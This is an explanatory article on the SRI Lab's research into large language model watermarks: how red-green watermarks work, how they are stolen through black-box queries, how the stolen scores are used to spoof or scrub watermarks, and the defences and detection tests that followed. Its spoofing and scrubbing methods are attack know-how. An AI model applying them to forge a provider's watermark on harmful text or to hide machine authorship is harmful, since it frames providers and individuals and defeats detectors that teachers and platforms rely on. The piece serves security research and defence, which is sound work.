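# SRI Lab at ETH Zurich: watermark stealing and the robustness of LLM watermarks

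## What is an LLM watermark, and what did the SRI Lab set out to test?

A watermark for a large language model (LLM) is a statistical pattern in the model's output that readers do not notice. The provider creates it by steering the model's choice of words with a secret key, a number that only the provider knows. The provider can then use the key to run a test, called a detector, that finds the pattern and so traces the text to the model. Teachers or online platforms could use such a test to recognise machine-written text without guessing from its style.

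In 2023 OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and other companies pledged to deploy watermarks, and some researchers judged the existing schemes fit for use. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) disputed that judgment. The three belong to the SRI Lab (Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems) at ETH Zurich, which has since published a series of papers on how well watermarks withstand attempts to forge them, remove them or detect their presence.

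### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At many points in a sentence, several continuations would do equally well, and watermarking relies on this.

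*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the red-green watermark, on which most of the lab's work builds. Before each token, the program combines the secret key with the last h tokens of the text, where h is called the context size, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a fraction γ of green tokens (usually 0.25 or 0.5) and a remainder of red tokens. Since the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same split, the provider can later reconstruct every split from the key and the text.

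The program then adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of each green token and leaves the red ones unchanged. With δ = 2, a green token's weight is multiplied by e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 25% probability before the bonus, they have about 71% after it. The bonus has little effect when the model has only one sensible choice. After "Barack", the token "Obama" may have a probability of 99%, which falls only to about 93% if the token is red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a hard version that forbids red tokens, but rejected it for practical use because it would spoil the text by banning near-certain words that happened to be red.

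Because of this leniency, the watermark signal is weak in predictable text, such as computer code and passages that a model has memorised. In one failure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues printed, the model reproduced a sports report nearly word for word, and the result contained slightly fewer green tokens than would be expected by chance.

### What the detector counts

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the split at each position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce. For a text of L tokens the score is

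z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ)).

The term γL is the expected count of green tokens in text written without knowledge of the key, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count. The p-value, 1 − Φ(z), is the probability that such text would score at least z by chance, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

In a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 8.7. If the detector counts 160, then z ≈ 6.9, and the probability of a count that high by chance is about two in a trillion. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector flags the text if at least 135 tokens are green, just over a third of the total.

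At a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of L, so a watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. The 160 green tokens above are 40% of the text, but a 100-token passage with the same share scores only about 3.5, which is below the threshold. A strong watermark can be detected in far less text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave an example of a 36-token text with 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance. In their experiments with texts of about 200 tokens, δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, the detector caught 99.4% of the watermarked texts at a threshold of z = 4 and flagged none of the human ones.

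The threshold fixes the false positive rate, the share of texts without the watermark that the detector wrongly flags. At z = 4 this rate is about 3 in 100,000, provided that the colours of the tokens are independent. Repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green all forty times an article repeats the name. Counting each repeated sequence only once corrects for this. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) checked the test on real text in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. Without the correction, the test flagged more unwatermarked texts than its p-values predicted, and the correction removed most of the discrepancy.

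### Spoofing, scrubbing and false accusations

A high score shows that a text contains the pattern, but not who put it there, and a low score does not show that a human wrote the text. An attacker can therefore try to forge the pattern in other text or remove it from a model's output.

Spoofing means producing text that the detector attributes to a model that did not write it. This most obviously harms the provider, because somebody can write abusive or dangerous text and imprint the provider's watermark on it so that the company gets blamed. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) raised this danger early in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and showed, as a proof of concept, that a person could learn enough about a simple watermark by querying the model to compose such a text by hand. Some watermarks also encode the identity of the customer who requested the text, so a forgery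 could incriminate an individual. If forgeries become common, a positive result will no longer be good evidence that the model wrote the text.

Scrubbing is the opposite attack, in which someone rewrites watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it. This harms people who rely on the detector, such as a teacher looking for plagiarism or a shop trying to keep out machine-written reviews. The scrubber benefits from a powerful model while hiding that they used it.

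Even without an attack, a detector's errors can lead to false accusations. Suppose a group of universities checks 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves. A false positive rate of 1% would lead to about 1,000 false accusations, a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 100, and a detection threshold of z = 4 to about three. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that in a classroom a false accusation is serious, while a correct detection brings little benefit. A platform that uses the watermark as one of several signals for detecting spam can tolerate more errors.

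For this reason, Jovanović and colleagues evaluated attacks only against detectors set to a false positive rate of one in 1,000 or lower. Many earlier studies had instead reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. AUC averages over lenient and strict thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss many watermarked texts at the low false positive rates needed in practice.

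### Context size and the supposed trade-off

The main variants of the red-green watermark differ in what decides a token's colour. KGW-Soft is the original scheme with its bonus δ. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unigram, and the second paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced SelfHash and Sum. In the table, a hash is a number that a fixed function assigns to a token.

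| Scheme | Context size | What decides a token's colour, besides the key | Colours that one replaced token can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | Nothing; one green list serves for the whole text | Its own |
| KGW-Soft | 1 | The preceding token | Its own and the next |
| SelfHash | 3, plus the candidate token | The candidate's hash, and the smallest hash among the candidate and the three tokens before it | Its own and some of the next three |
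| Sum | 3 | The sum of the three preceding hashes | Its own and the next three |

A large context seemed to make scrubbing easier because every edit also damages the watermark further down the text, as the last column shows. It also seemed to make spoofing harder, because a forger has more splits to learn. In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that an attacker who wants to tabulate every red list by brute force must submit |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion for h = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for h = 3. They recommended a context of two or three tokens for the plain scheme as a compromise.

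Other researchers treated the idea as a general trade-off, in which making a watermark more resistant to one attack makes it more vulnerable to the other. Zhao and colleagues deliberately favored robustness. They proved that Unigram withstands twice as many edits as KGW-Soft, but conceded that an attacker could more easily guess a list that never changes. They argued that a meaningful attack could still be "surprisingly difficult" without access to the original model, and that a provider could replace the list from time to time.

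SelfHash seemed to partly resolve the conflict between resisting edits and resisting spoofing. Its seed uses only the smallest of four hashes, together with the candidate token's own hash, so replacing a nearby word often doesn't change a token's colour. An attacker who doesn't know which word mattered still has to consider a long context. SelfHash became the recommended variant, and by early 2024 researchers generally regarded it as safe from spoofing.

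There was encouraging evidence that watermarks in long texts survive scrubbing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark, with prizes for the best. The detector still recognised the rewritten text after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, lowered the detector's AUC, but it recovered to above 0.9 by 600 tokens.

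This resilience has two causes. A paraphrase usually keeps some names and phrases, which preserve fragments of the pattern. A small surplus of green tokens also becomes stronger evidence as the text gets longer. At γ = 0.25, a text with only 30% green tokens reaches z = 4 at 1,200 tokens.

Sadasivan and colleagues disagreed. They ran a paraphraser repeatedly over its own output and cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. However, their passages were about 300 tokens long, so the result did not disprove the claim about long texts.

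That claim assumed that the scrubber doesn't know which tokens are green. In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described how somebody with the key could run a paraphrasing model, subtract δ from the green tokens' scores, and bring the green count back to exactly what chance would give. They treated this as a problem for a provider whose key had leaked. The lab's idea was that an attacker does not need the key, because a rough copy of the rules might work nearly as well. Jovanović and colleagues call building such a copy from a model's answers "watermark stealing". It requires only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send prompts and read the replies.

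If stealing works, it undermines the trade-off. An attacker can use the same copy of the rules to forge watermarked text, by favouring certain tokens, or to scrub the watermark, by avoiding them. A scheme that is easy to learn therefore loses its resistance to scrubbing as well. The lab set out to test both attacks with one stolen set of rules, and reported success rates above 80% on average for less than $50 in queries.

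### The lab's watermark papers

MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) covered the stealing results in March 2024, and the paper reporting them appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In May, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) examined whether outsiders can tell that a model has a watermark. By December the group had also written *Discovering Clues of Spoofed LM Watermarks*, on recognising forgeries. That month, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) applied all three lines of work to a watermark in commercial use in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. At a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that existing watermarks for openly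 published models do not survive the changes users commonly make to those models. Two papers from 2025 appeared at ICLR 2026. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses a red-green signal to identify a model rather than a text, and the other paper presents a watermark for diffusion language models. A February 2026 preprint by Gloaguen, Staab, Jovanović and Vechev offers a general theory of watermark design.

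The later papers build watermarks as well as attack them. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, often several at once, so the tokens that should determine a red-green split may not exist yet. Watermarking only the positions whose context is complete leaves too few green tokens to detect. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's probabilities for the blanks to give each token the bonus it would earn on average over the possible contexts. They also favour tokens that would turn their neighbours green. The ordinary red-green detector, unchanged, catches more than 99% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the limit the lab set in the stealing paper.

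*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026 preprint) treats watermark design as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to maximise each token's expected score while keeping the altered probabilities close to the original ones. If closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best solution is to add a constant to the logits of the green tokens, as the 2023 scheme does. Other measures yield other known watermarks, including SynthID-Text. Some designs preserve the original probabilities only on average over the random scores. These give a stronger signal and better text, but in the optimal case the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

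## How does watermark stealing work, and how far does it succeed?

Every red-green scheme relies on a secret key, and watermark stealing tries to do without it. Jovanović and colleagues studied an attacker who has only black-box access to the model and cannot run the detector. The attacker knows that the answers carry a watermark and which scheme and parameters the provider uses, but not the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard assumption in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key becomes public. The attacker also has their own language model, which can be any openly published one.

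*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* also considers two situations that are easier for the attacker, though its main results assume neither. In one, the provider offers a public detector that returns only yes or no. In the other, the attacker has responses the same model generated before the provider turned the watermark on. The paper excludes detectors that report the exact z-score, because these would directly expose the green and red lists.

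### Guessing which tokens are green

In the lab's experiments, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the bonus δ was 4, enough to raise the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to about 95%. Each green token becomes nearly four times as likely, and each red one about one-fourteenth as likely. Readers don't notice this shift in a single answer, but it is visible in token statistics across thousands of answers.

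The attacker therefore counts how often each token follows each context in the watermarked answers, and how often it does so in ordinary text, such as answers from their own model. A token that is much more common in the watermarked text is probably green in that context. Jovanović and colleagues turn the comparison into a score between 0 and 1:

s = min(p_w / p_b, c) / c if p_w / p_b ≥ 1, and s = 0 otherwise.

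Here p_w is the token's frequency after the context in watermarked text, p_b is its frequency in ordinary text, and c is a cap that limits the influence of extreme ratios. The authors set c to 2. Suppose that a token follows some context 30% of the time in watermarked text and 10% of the time in ordinary text. The ratio is 3, the cap reduces it to 2, and dividing by c gives a score of 1. At 15% against 10%, the score would be 0.75. At 5% against 10%, it would be 0 because the ratio is below 1. The two sets of text come from different models, but the attack worked about as well when the authors used the same model for both.

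The main difficulty is a shortage of data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 125 trillion possible three-token contexts, while 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens contain no more than 24 million tokens. Most contexts never occur, and many others occur only once or twice. The attack ignores scores based on very few occurrences and supplements the rest with partial contexts, counting how often a token appears when one or two particular tokens are among the preceding three, and how often it appears overall.

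Partial contexts are especially useful against SelfHash, whose seed depends only on the candidate token's own hash and the smallest hash among the candidate and the three tokens before it. If one of the preceding tokens has the smallest hash, the other two have no influence, so counts for that token alone contain the same signal as counts for the full context and are based on many more examples. The attacker does not know the hashes but can guess which token matters, because adding a second token to the context then hardly changes the pattern of scores. Using only the smallest hash helps SelfHash withstand edits but also makes it easier to learn. Removing partial contexts from the attack reduced average spoofing success from around 80% to below 50%.

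### One set of scores for two attacks

The attacker forges a text by generating it with their own model and raising the logit of each candidate token in proportion to its score. This imitates the bonus the provider gives to green tokens, except that the attacker can only estimate which tokens are green. The attacker scrubs a text by running a paraphrasing model over it and lowering the same logits instead. Neither attack needs further queries to the watermarked model, so an attacker who has stolen the watermark once can forge or scrub any number of texts.

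In one of the paper's examples, a model's story about a playground game of capture the flag had a z-score of 29.9. The paraphraser Dipper reduced this to 6.9, still far above the usual threshold. With the stolen scores, Dipper produced a version with a z-score of 0.8, which is no higher than ordinary human text might get.

### What the lab measured

The lab watermarked two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker collected 30,000 answers to news-like prompts, for about $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, although success levelled off at around 10,000 answers. The lab tested the attacks on prompts from other collections.

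A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 flagged it and GPT-4 gave it an average score of at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. A scrubbed text had to escape the same detector and stay close in meaning to the original, according to an automatic similarity measure.

When the attacker used Mistral-7B, an open model, 80–86% of forgeries against SelfHash succeeded on creative-writing prompts and book reports. With three other open models, the rate ranged from 55% to 95%. One successful forgery, with a z-score of 9.7, was an email asking the city of Berkeley to refund a basketball camp because it was boring.

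Forgeries of harmful text succeeded just as often. The larger Llama model refused every harmful request in the test set, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. An attacker using Mistral-7B could still produce harmful answers bearing the Llama model's watermark in 87% of attempts, even though the stolen scores came from harmless answers.

Jovanović and colleagues tested scrubbing on watermarked texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, since earlier work had found long texts hard to scrub. The paraphraser Dipper alone removed the SelfHash watermark from 0–3% of the texts, compared with 76–90% when it used the stolen scores. Without stolen scores, paraphrasing with ChatGPT removed it from 16–20%, and five rounds of Dipper removed it from 12–32%.

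The table compares four schemes. The forgeries answer creative-writing and harmful prompts, and the scrubbed texts are answers to two sets of writing prompts.

| Scheme | Forged with Mistral-7B | Scrubbed by Dipper alone | Scrubbed by Dipper with stolen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| KGW-Soft | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

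Under the supposed trade-off, Unigram, KGW-Soft and SelfHash should be easier to forge but harder to scrub. The last column shows that they resist scrubbing only when the attacker has not stolen the watermark. Sum fits the trade-off better. All three preceding tokens affect its colours, so partial contexts reveal less, and it was the hardest of the four to forge. With Llama-2-7B as the attacker's model, only 22–43% of attempts to forge Sum succeeded across three sets of prompts. However, a plain paraphrase usually removes it. A larger context therefore still hinders forgers, but a provider cannot protect a watermark from scrubbing by accepting a higher risk of forgery.

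### How far the results carry over

The experiments leave some questions open because the models were small by commercial standards and the bonus was strong. The attacker also knew the scheme and its context size. A provider may not disclose these, so a real attacker might have to work them out first. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no text watermark in active use on which they could test the method, although the lab later applied it to SynthID-Text.

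The attack did less well in an independent test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, reran the lab's method on Llama 3.1 8B with δ = 2, half the original bonus, and context sizes of one and three. Scrubbing still removed the watermark from 75–88% of texts, but only 41–53% both lost the watermark and scored at least 3 out of 5 with an automatic judge. By the same standard, Dipper succeeded on 59–80% without any stolen information. In the spoofing test, the detector accepted only 0–1% of the forgeries.

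The scrubbing results conflict with the lab's less than they may seem to. The lab had chosen long texts on which Dipper almost always failed, whereas Dipper did well by itself in this benchmark, leaving less room for stolen scores to help. The spoofing result is harder to explain. A smaller bonus leaves a weaker trace in the answers, and the lab kept δ = 4 in later experiments with a three-token context to ensure high spoofing rates. But it also obtained forgeries at δ = 2 with shorter contexts, so the bonus may not be the whole reason. Li and colleagues also ran a rival attack in the same settings, and the detector accepted 98–100% of its forgeries. That attack requires the model's token probabilities, which black-box access does not provide. The watermark was therefore forgeable, but the lab's 80% figure does not necessarily hold for every red-green watermark.

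### Traces in forged texts

In the lab's next paper on the subject, *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) looked for a defence. They start from the fact that a forger learns from a limited collection of answers. The forger can favour green tokens where they have seen a context and the token that follows it. Elsewhere they have to choose without knowing the colour, so the token is green only as often as chance allows. The provider's own program has access to the colours in every context. In a forged text, green tokens should therefore be concentrated in common word sequences, which the forger is likely to have seen.

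The test checks for this concentration in texts that the ordinary detector has already flagged. The null hypothesis is that the watermark is genuine, and the alternative is that somebody forged it. For each token, the provider records the colour (1 for green, 0 for red) and how often the token and its context appear in a large collection of web text. This collection stands in for the forger's training data, which the provider does not have. The test statistic is the correlation between colour and frequency. If the two were unrelated in genuine text, the correlation multiplied by √T, where T is the number of tokens, would approximately follow a standard normal distribution, and the provider could calculate a p-value from it.

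Genuine text does contain some correlation, however, because the bonus has almost no effect where only one continuation makes sense, and such sequences tend to be common. To allow for this, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and has it write a new continuation, which is certain to be genuine. The test then compares the correlation S in the suspect text with the correlation S′ in the new one:

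Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′).

Here T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts without the shared opening. Under the null hypothesis, Z follows a standard normal distribution, and a value far from zero indicates a forgery. Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a version that needs no new text, but its assumptions held only for a context of three tokens, and it detected fewer forgeries.

They tried the test on the lab's own stealing method and on distillation, in which the forger trains a model directly on watermarked answers. The table shows the share of forgeries the test identified when its threshold was set to wrongly reject about 1% of genuine texts.

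| Forging method | Context size | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

At 3,000 tokens, the test detects more than 90% of forgeries in every case. But the forgeries in the 2024 experiments averaged about 450 tokens, and at 500 tokens the test misses between 38% and 84%. The longer samples were several texts of 50 to 400 tokens joined together. A provider can also join texts if it knows they come from one source, such as a single account. The test is often inconclusive for one short text, and failure to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the text is genuine.

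The test also has no theoretical guarantee of detecting a forgery, and the researchers expect that forgers who learn the vocabulary splits adaptively might avoid leaving such traces. Someone with a leaked key could produce text hardly distinguishable from the provider's. The test addresses only forgers who learn the watermark, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes a few words in a genuine answer to make it offensive, since the rest of the text still carries the real watermark.

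### Using several keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested that a provider could use more than one key. Changing keys from token to token does not work well, because the detector has to check all of them. With two keys and a quarter of the vocabulary green under each, 44% of tokens in ordinary text are green under at least one key, which makes the watermark hard to detect.

Jovanović and colleagues tested a milder version in which the provider picks a key at random for each answer. The attacker's 30,000 samples then mixed watermarks from different keys, with only about 7,500 answers per key when there were four. Spoofing still succeeded in 78–81% of attempts with two or three keys and in 68–73% with four. They suspected that the traces of different keys often lie in different parts of the language, so they seldom conflict over the same token. They concluded that multiple keys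 were not yet a viable defence.

If that explanation is right, a forged text should contain traces of several keys, which the provider can use to detect the forgery. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), Aremu, Hussein and colleagues also pick one key per answer, but they accept a text as genuine only if the detector finds exactly one key, and treat two or more as a sign of forgery. In their experiments, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as high as 87% with one key to as low as 1% with four. The detector's overall false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate in the lab's experiments.

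The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Suppose a forged text triggers each of r keys independently with the same probability p. The chance that it triggers exactly one is rp(1−p)^(r−1), which is greatest at p = 1/r. The forger's success rate is therefore at most 42% with four keys, and this limit only falls to about 37% with a very large number of keys. The guarantee's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how many answers the forger has collected.

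The multi-key defence depends on the forger being unable to tell which answers share a key. The first version of the paper, *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (2025), included an attacker who received answers labelled by key. With 5,000 labelled answers per key, a classifier learned to sort new answers with 92% accuracy, and the attacker's forgeries succeeded 65% of the time. A real attacker would not normally have such labels. Even so, the later version states that a lack of labels alone does not prove that sorting is impossible, or that the keys respond independently to a forged text. The method is also not meant to prevent scrubbing.

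Jovanović and colleagues also proposed revisiting watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys, since their attack works by detecting changes in those probabilities. They warned that this averaging does not help a provider that uses a fixed key. A later stealing method, presented in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), outperformed the lab's method at both forging and scrubbing with 10,000 samples, including on a watermark of this kind.

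## What can a model's answers reveal about hidden watermarks and copied documents?

The stealing attack assumes that the attacker knows which watermark a model carries. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* covers the earlier step of finding out, without the key, whether the model has a watermark at all. The lab developed a statistical test for each of the three main families of schemes, and the tests require only black-box access. The designers of two of these families had tried to leave the model's probabilities unchanged, partly so that users could not detect the watermark.

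### A bias that follows the last few tokens

A red-green split depends only on the last few tokens, so the lab asked models to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence in its answer, so the digits fill the context that determines the split, and the verb is too far back to affect it.

An unwatermarked model may tend to choose mangoes, and the verb may slightly affect how often it does. But there is no reason to expect it to choose them often after sevens and rarely after fours, regardless of the verb. A red-green watermark causes this kind of pattern.

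The lab combined ten verbs with nine digits and collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. It calculated the log-odds of the most popular fruit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of answers that name it. If that fruit is the only green word on the list, the watermark raises its log-odds by δ at normal sampling settings. The test flags every combination whose log-odds are unusually far above or below the median, then counts how many verbs show the same deviation for each digit. The test statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest counts. The p-value is the share of 10,000 random shuffles of the 90 values that give a difference at least as large.

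### Repeated answers and remembered contexts

Fixed-sampling watermarks keep the model's token probabilities but replace the random draws with entries from a secret list of k random entries. For each answer, the provider starts at a random point in the list and uses the entries in order to choose the tokens. Averaged over all possible lists, the answers follow the model's own distribution. But a real provider has only one list, and the same prompt with the same starting point always produces the same answer, so a prompt can have at most k different answers.

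Each query misses a given starting point with probability 1 − 1/k, so the expected number of distinct answers after n queries is

R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

For a list of k = 256 entries and n = 1,000 queries, the term (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.02, which gives about 251 distinct answers. An unmarked model that continues "This is the story of" for 50 tokens should produce 1,000. With k = 2,048, the expected number is about 791, which is still easy to tell from 1,000. With a million entries it would be 999.5, so the test would need far more queries. But a longer list also makes the watermark harder for the provider's own detector to find.

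Cached schemes also aim to preserve the probabilities on average. They derive a random adjustment from the key and the last few tokens, so a repeated context would bring the same adjustment every time, and the probabilities would no longer be preserved on average. To prevent this, the provider stores the contexts it has used and switches the watermark off when one recurs.

This precaution makes the watermark detectable. The lab asked a model to write out a random string and then pick one of two fruits. The first query puts the string in the cache, so 75 further answers show the model's true preference. The tester then repeats the query another 75 times, clearing the cache between queries, for example by waiting or changing accounts. These answers show the watermarked preference. With the scheme δ-reweight, a model whose true preference is about 50:50 picks the same fruit every time when watermarked.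 If the provider drops the cache, the red-green test finds the watermark.

### What the tests found

The lab tried the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama, Yi and Qwen families. It ran each model without a watermark and with watermarking schemes from all three scheme families. The costs below assume OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

| Family | What an outsider can observe | Queries | Cost |
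|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Word choice varies with the last few tokens, whatever came before them | About 9,000 | Under $3 |
| Fixed-sampling | The same answers recur | 1,000 | Under $0.30 |
| Cached | The choice changes once a context has been used | 150 | About $0.10 |

In almost every setting, the median p-value fell below 0.05 when, and only when, the model carried a watermark from the family being tested. The exceptions were two red-green settings on Qwen2-7B, where the test missed the watermark. Single runs of the cached test were less reliable than the medians suggest. On Llama 2 13B, they detected the cached scheme DiPmark only 56–62% of the time. Attempts to hide the watermarks had little effect. The red-green test still worked when the provider switched between three keys, and turning the watermark off for every second query hid only one scheme.

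Once the red-green test succeeds, the tester can estimate the bonus δ from the same answers. Finding the context size takes about 5,000 more queries, or 50,000 for a version that also works on SelfHash. An attacker can use both estimates to prepare for watermark stealing.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) describes another method, using pairs of prompts with nearly the same distribution of answers. A given watermark key should shift the answers to both prompts in the same way, but random variation should not.

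In 2024 the lab also ran its three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998. The models may still have had one, because the tests cover only three families of watermarks and a provider could use a different kind. Even within those families, the lab has no theoretical guarantee of detection, and its tests could miss a watermark with a very long key or a weak bonus. The lab also queried the models through their APIs, and a provider may watermark only its consumer app, as Google later did with Gemini.

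### Can a watermark be undetectable?

In theory, a watermark can be made undetectable to users, and the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a scheme that mathematically guarantees this. The model first writes without a watermark until the text is sufficiently unpredictable, then uses that text as the seed for the rest. Such a passage is very unlikely to occur twice, so a tester cannot recreate the same context and look for a repeated bias. The lab's prompts depend on recreating the context with predictable text, such as a row of sevens.

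The scheme generates text slowly, and nobody had shown that it was practical when the lab wrote its paper. The lab therefore built a simpler version of the idea from a watermark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It applies the watermark only where the last h tokens were improbable enough, meaning that the sum of their negative log-probabilities passed a threshold. Raising the threshold made the watermark harder for outsiders to find, but also weakened the signal for the provider's detector. The outsiders' test lost power faster than the detector did, so a useful compromise may exist. However, the lab did not measure how well this version withstands scrubbing.

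Secrecy matters less if the provider announces its watermark. The lab worried that people who want to avoid detection would switch to unmarked models, and after an announcement they could do so without running any test. An attacker still benefits from learning the context size if the provider hasn't disclosed it. Outsiders can also use the tests to check whether a model has the watermark its provider claims. Undetectability is useful even when the watermark isn't secret, because if nobody can tell marked answers from unmarked ones, the watermark cannot have made them noticeably worse.

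### Watermarking documents to find out who copied them

Unlike the work described so far, where the provider holds the key and outsiders look for traces of it, *WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) gives the key to the owner of a collection of documents, who looks for traces of it in somebody else's model.

The model uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program selects a few relevant documents from a collection and adds them to the model's prompt. The operator can add documents to the collection at any time without retraining the model. If the operator has copied a newspaper's articles without permission, the newspaper sees only the model's answers, which may not quote a single sentence. The newspaper wants to determine from these answers whether the collection contains its articles. Jovanović and colleagues call this problem RAG dataset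 inference, and their method for solving it is Ward.

Before publishing the documents, the owner has a language model rephrase each one with a red-green watermark. To check a suspect system later, the owner sends it an open-ended question about each document. If the system has a copy of the document, it will probably retrieve that copy, and some of the watermarked word sequences will end up in the answer.

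The traces may be too weak to detect in any one answer, so Ward pools all the answers into one test. Suppose the owner collects 100 answers of 400 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens, with γ = 0.25. By chance, 10,000 would be green on average, with a standard deviation of about 87. A z-score of 4 requires about 10,346 green tokens, or 25.9%. A single answer with the same share of green tokens would score only 0.4. In practice the detector counts repeated sequences only once, so the number of usable tokens is somewhat smaller.

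The lab used a context size of two. A context this short helps the watermark survive rewording. Stealing is less of a danger than with a chatbot because nobody can request unlimited watermarked text.

### Why overlapping facts make the problem hard

Earlier work on related questions used old collections such as the Enron emails, which models may have seen in training. Those collections also lack the many documents reporting the same facts that real collections contain. The lab therefore built FARAD, the Fact-Redundant Article Dataset, from articles about fictional people and events. GPT-4o reduced each article to five key facts and ten minor ones. Four language models then each wrote a new article containing all the key facts and two of the minor ones, and could invent quotations. FARAD has 3,591 such groups of four articles.

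In the easy setting, the RAG system has at most one article from each group. In the hard setting, it has three articles from each of 1,000 groups. To represent an innocent operator, the lab gives the data owner the fourth article from 200 of these groups, so the system has none of the owner's documents but has most of the information in them.

The lab compared Ward with three simpler methods:

- FACTS asks a question that supposedly only a reader of the document could answer, and treats a successful answer as evidence of copying.
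- SIB sends the system the beginning of a document and checks whether the response resembles the rest and reads as predictable text.
- AAG simply asks the system whether the document is in its context.

SIB and AAG come from earlier research on detecting single documents. The lab adapted them by adding up their verdicts over the whole collection.

FACTS made no mistakes in the easy setting but failed in the hard one. In one FARAD group, for example, every article is about Zhao Wei, the fictional founder of a Fuzhou company that makes a solar-powered charger. An owner whose article nobody copied can ask about the charger and still get a correct answer, because the system has the information from other sources. In one hard test, FACTS flagged every innocent system for copying. SIB and AAG have a similar problem because articles on the same events resemble one another, and they also failed when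 the operator told its model not to reveal its sources. For SIB, the lab found no threshold that worked across all models and prompts in the hard setting.

Ward works even if a system could have learned the same facts elsewhere, because only the owner's wording carries the watermark. With 200 documents, it was right in every test, in both settings and with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. In the hard setting, it needed at most 80 documents to reach full accuracy. The threshold was a p-value of about 0.00003. The highest p-value for a system that used the owner's documents was below one in a billion, and the lowest for a system that did not was 0.0014. The lab put the cost of a check at under $2 per model.

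These tests assumed that the search program always finds the right document. With a real one, which retrieved the target for 93.6% of the questions, Ward still made no mistakes. It also worked when the operator blocked any sequence of ten tokens from the source documents, because the watermark survives in much shorter sequences. However, a longer context (h = 4 instead of 2) reduced accuracy in the hard setting to 80%.

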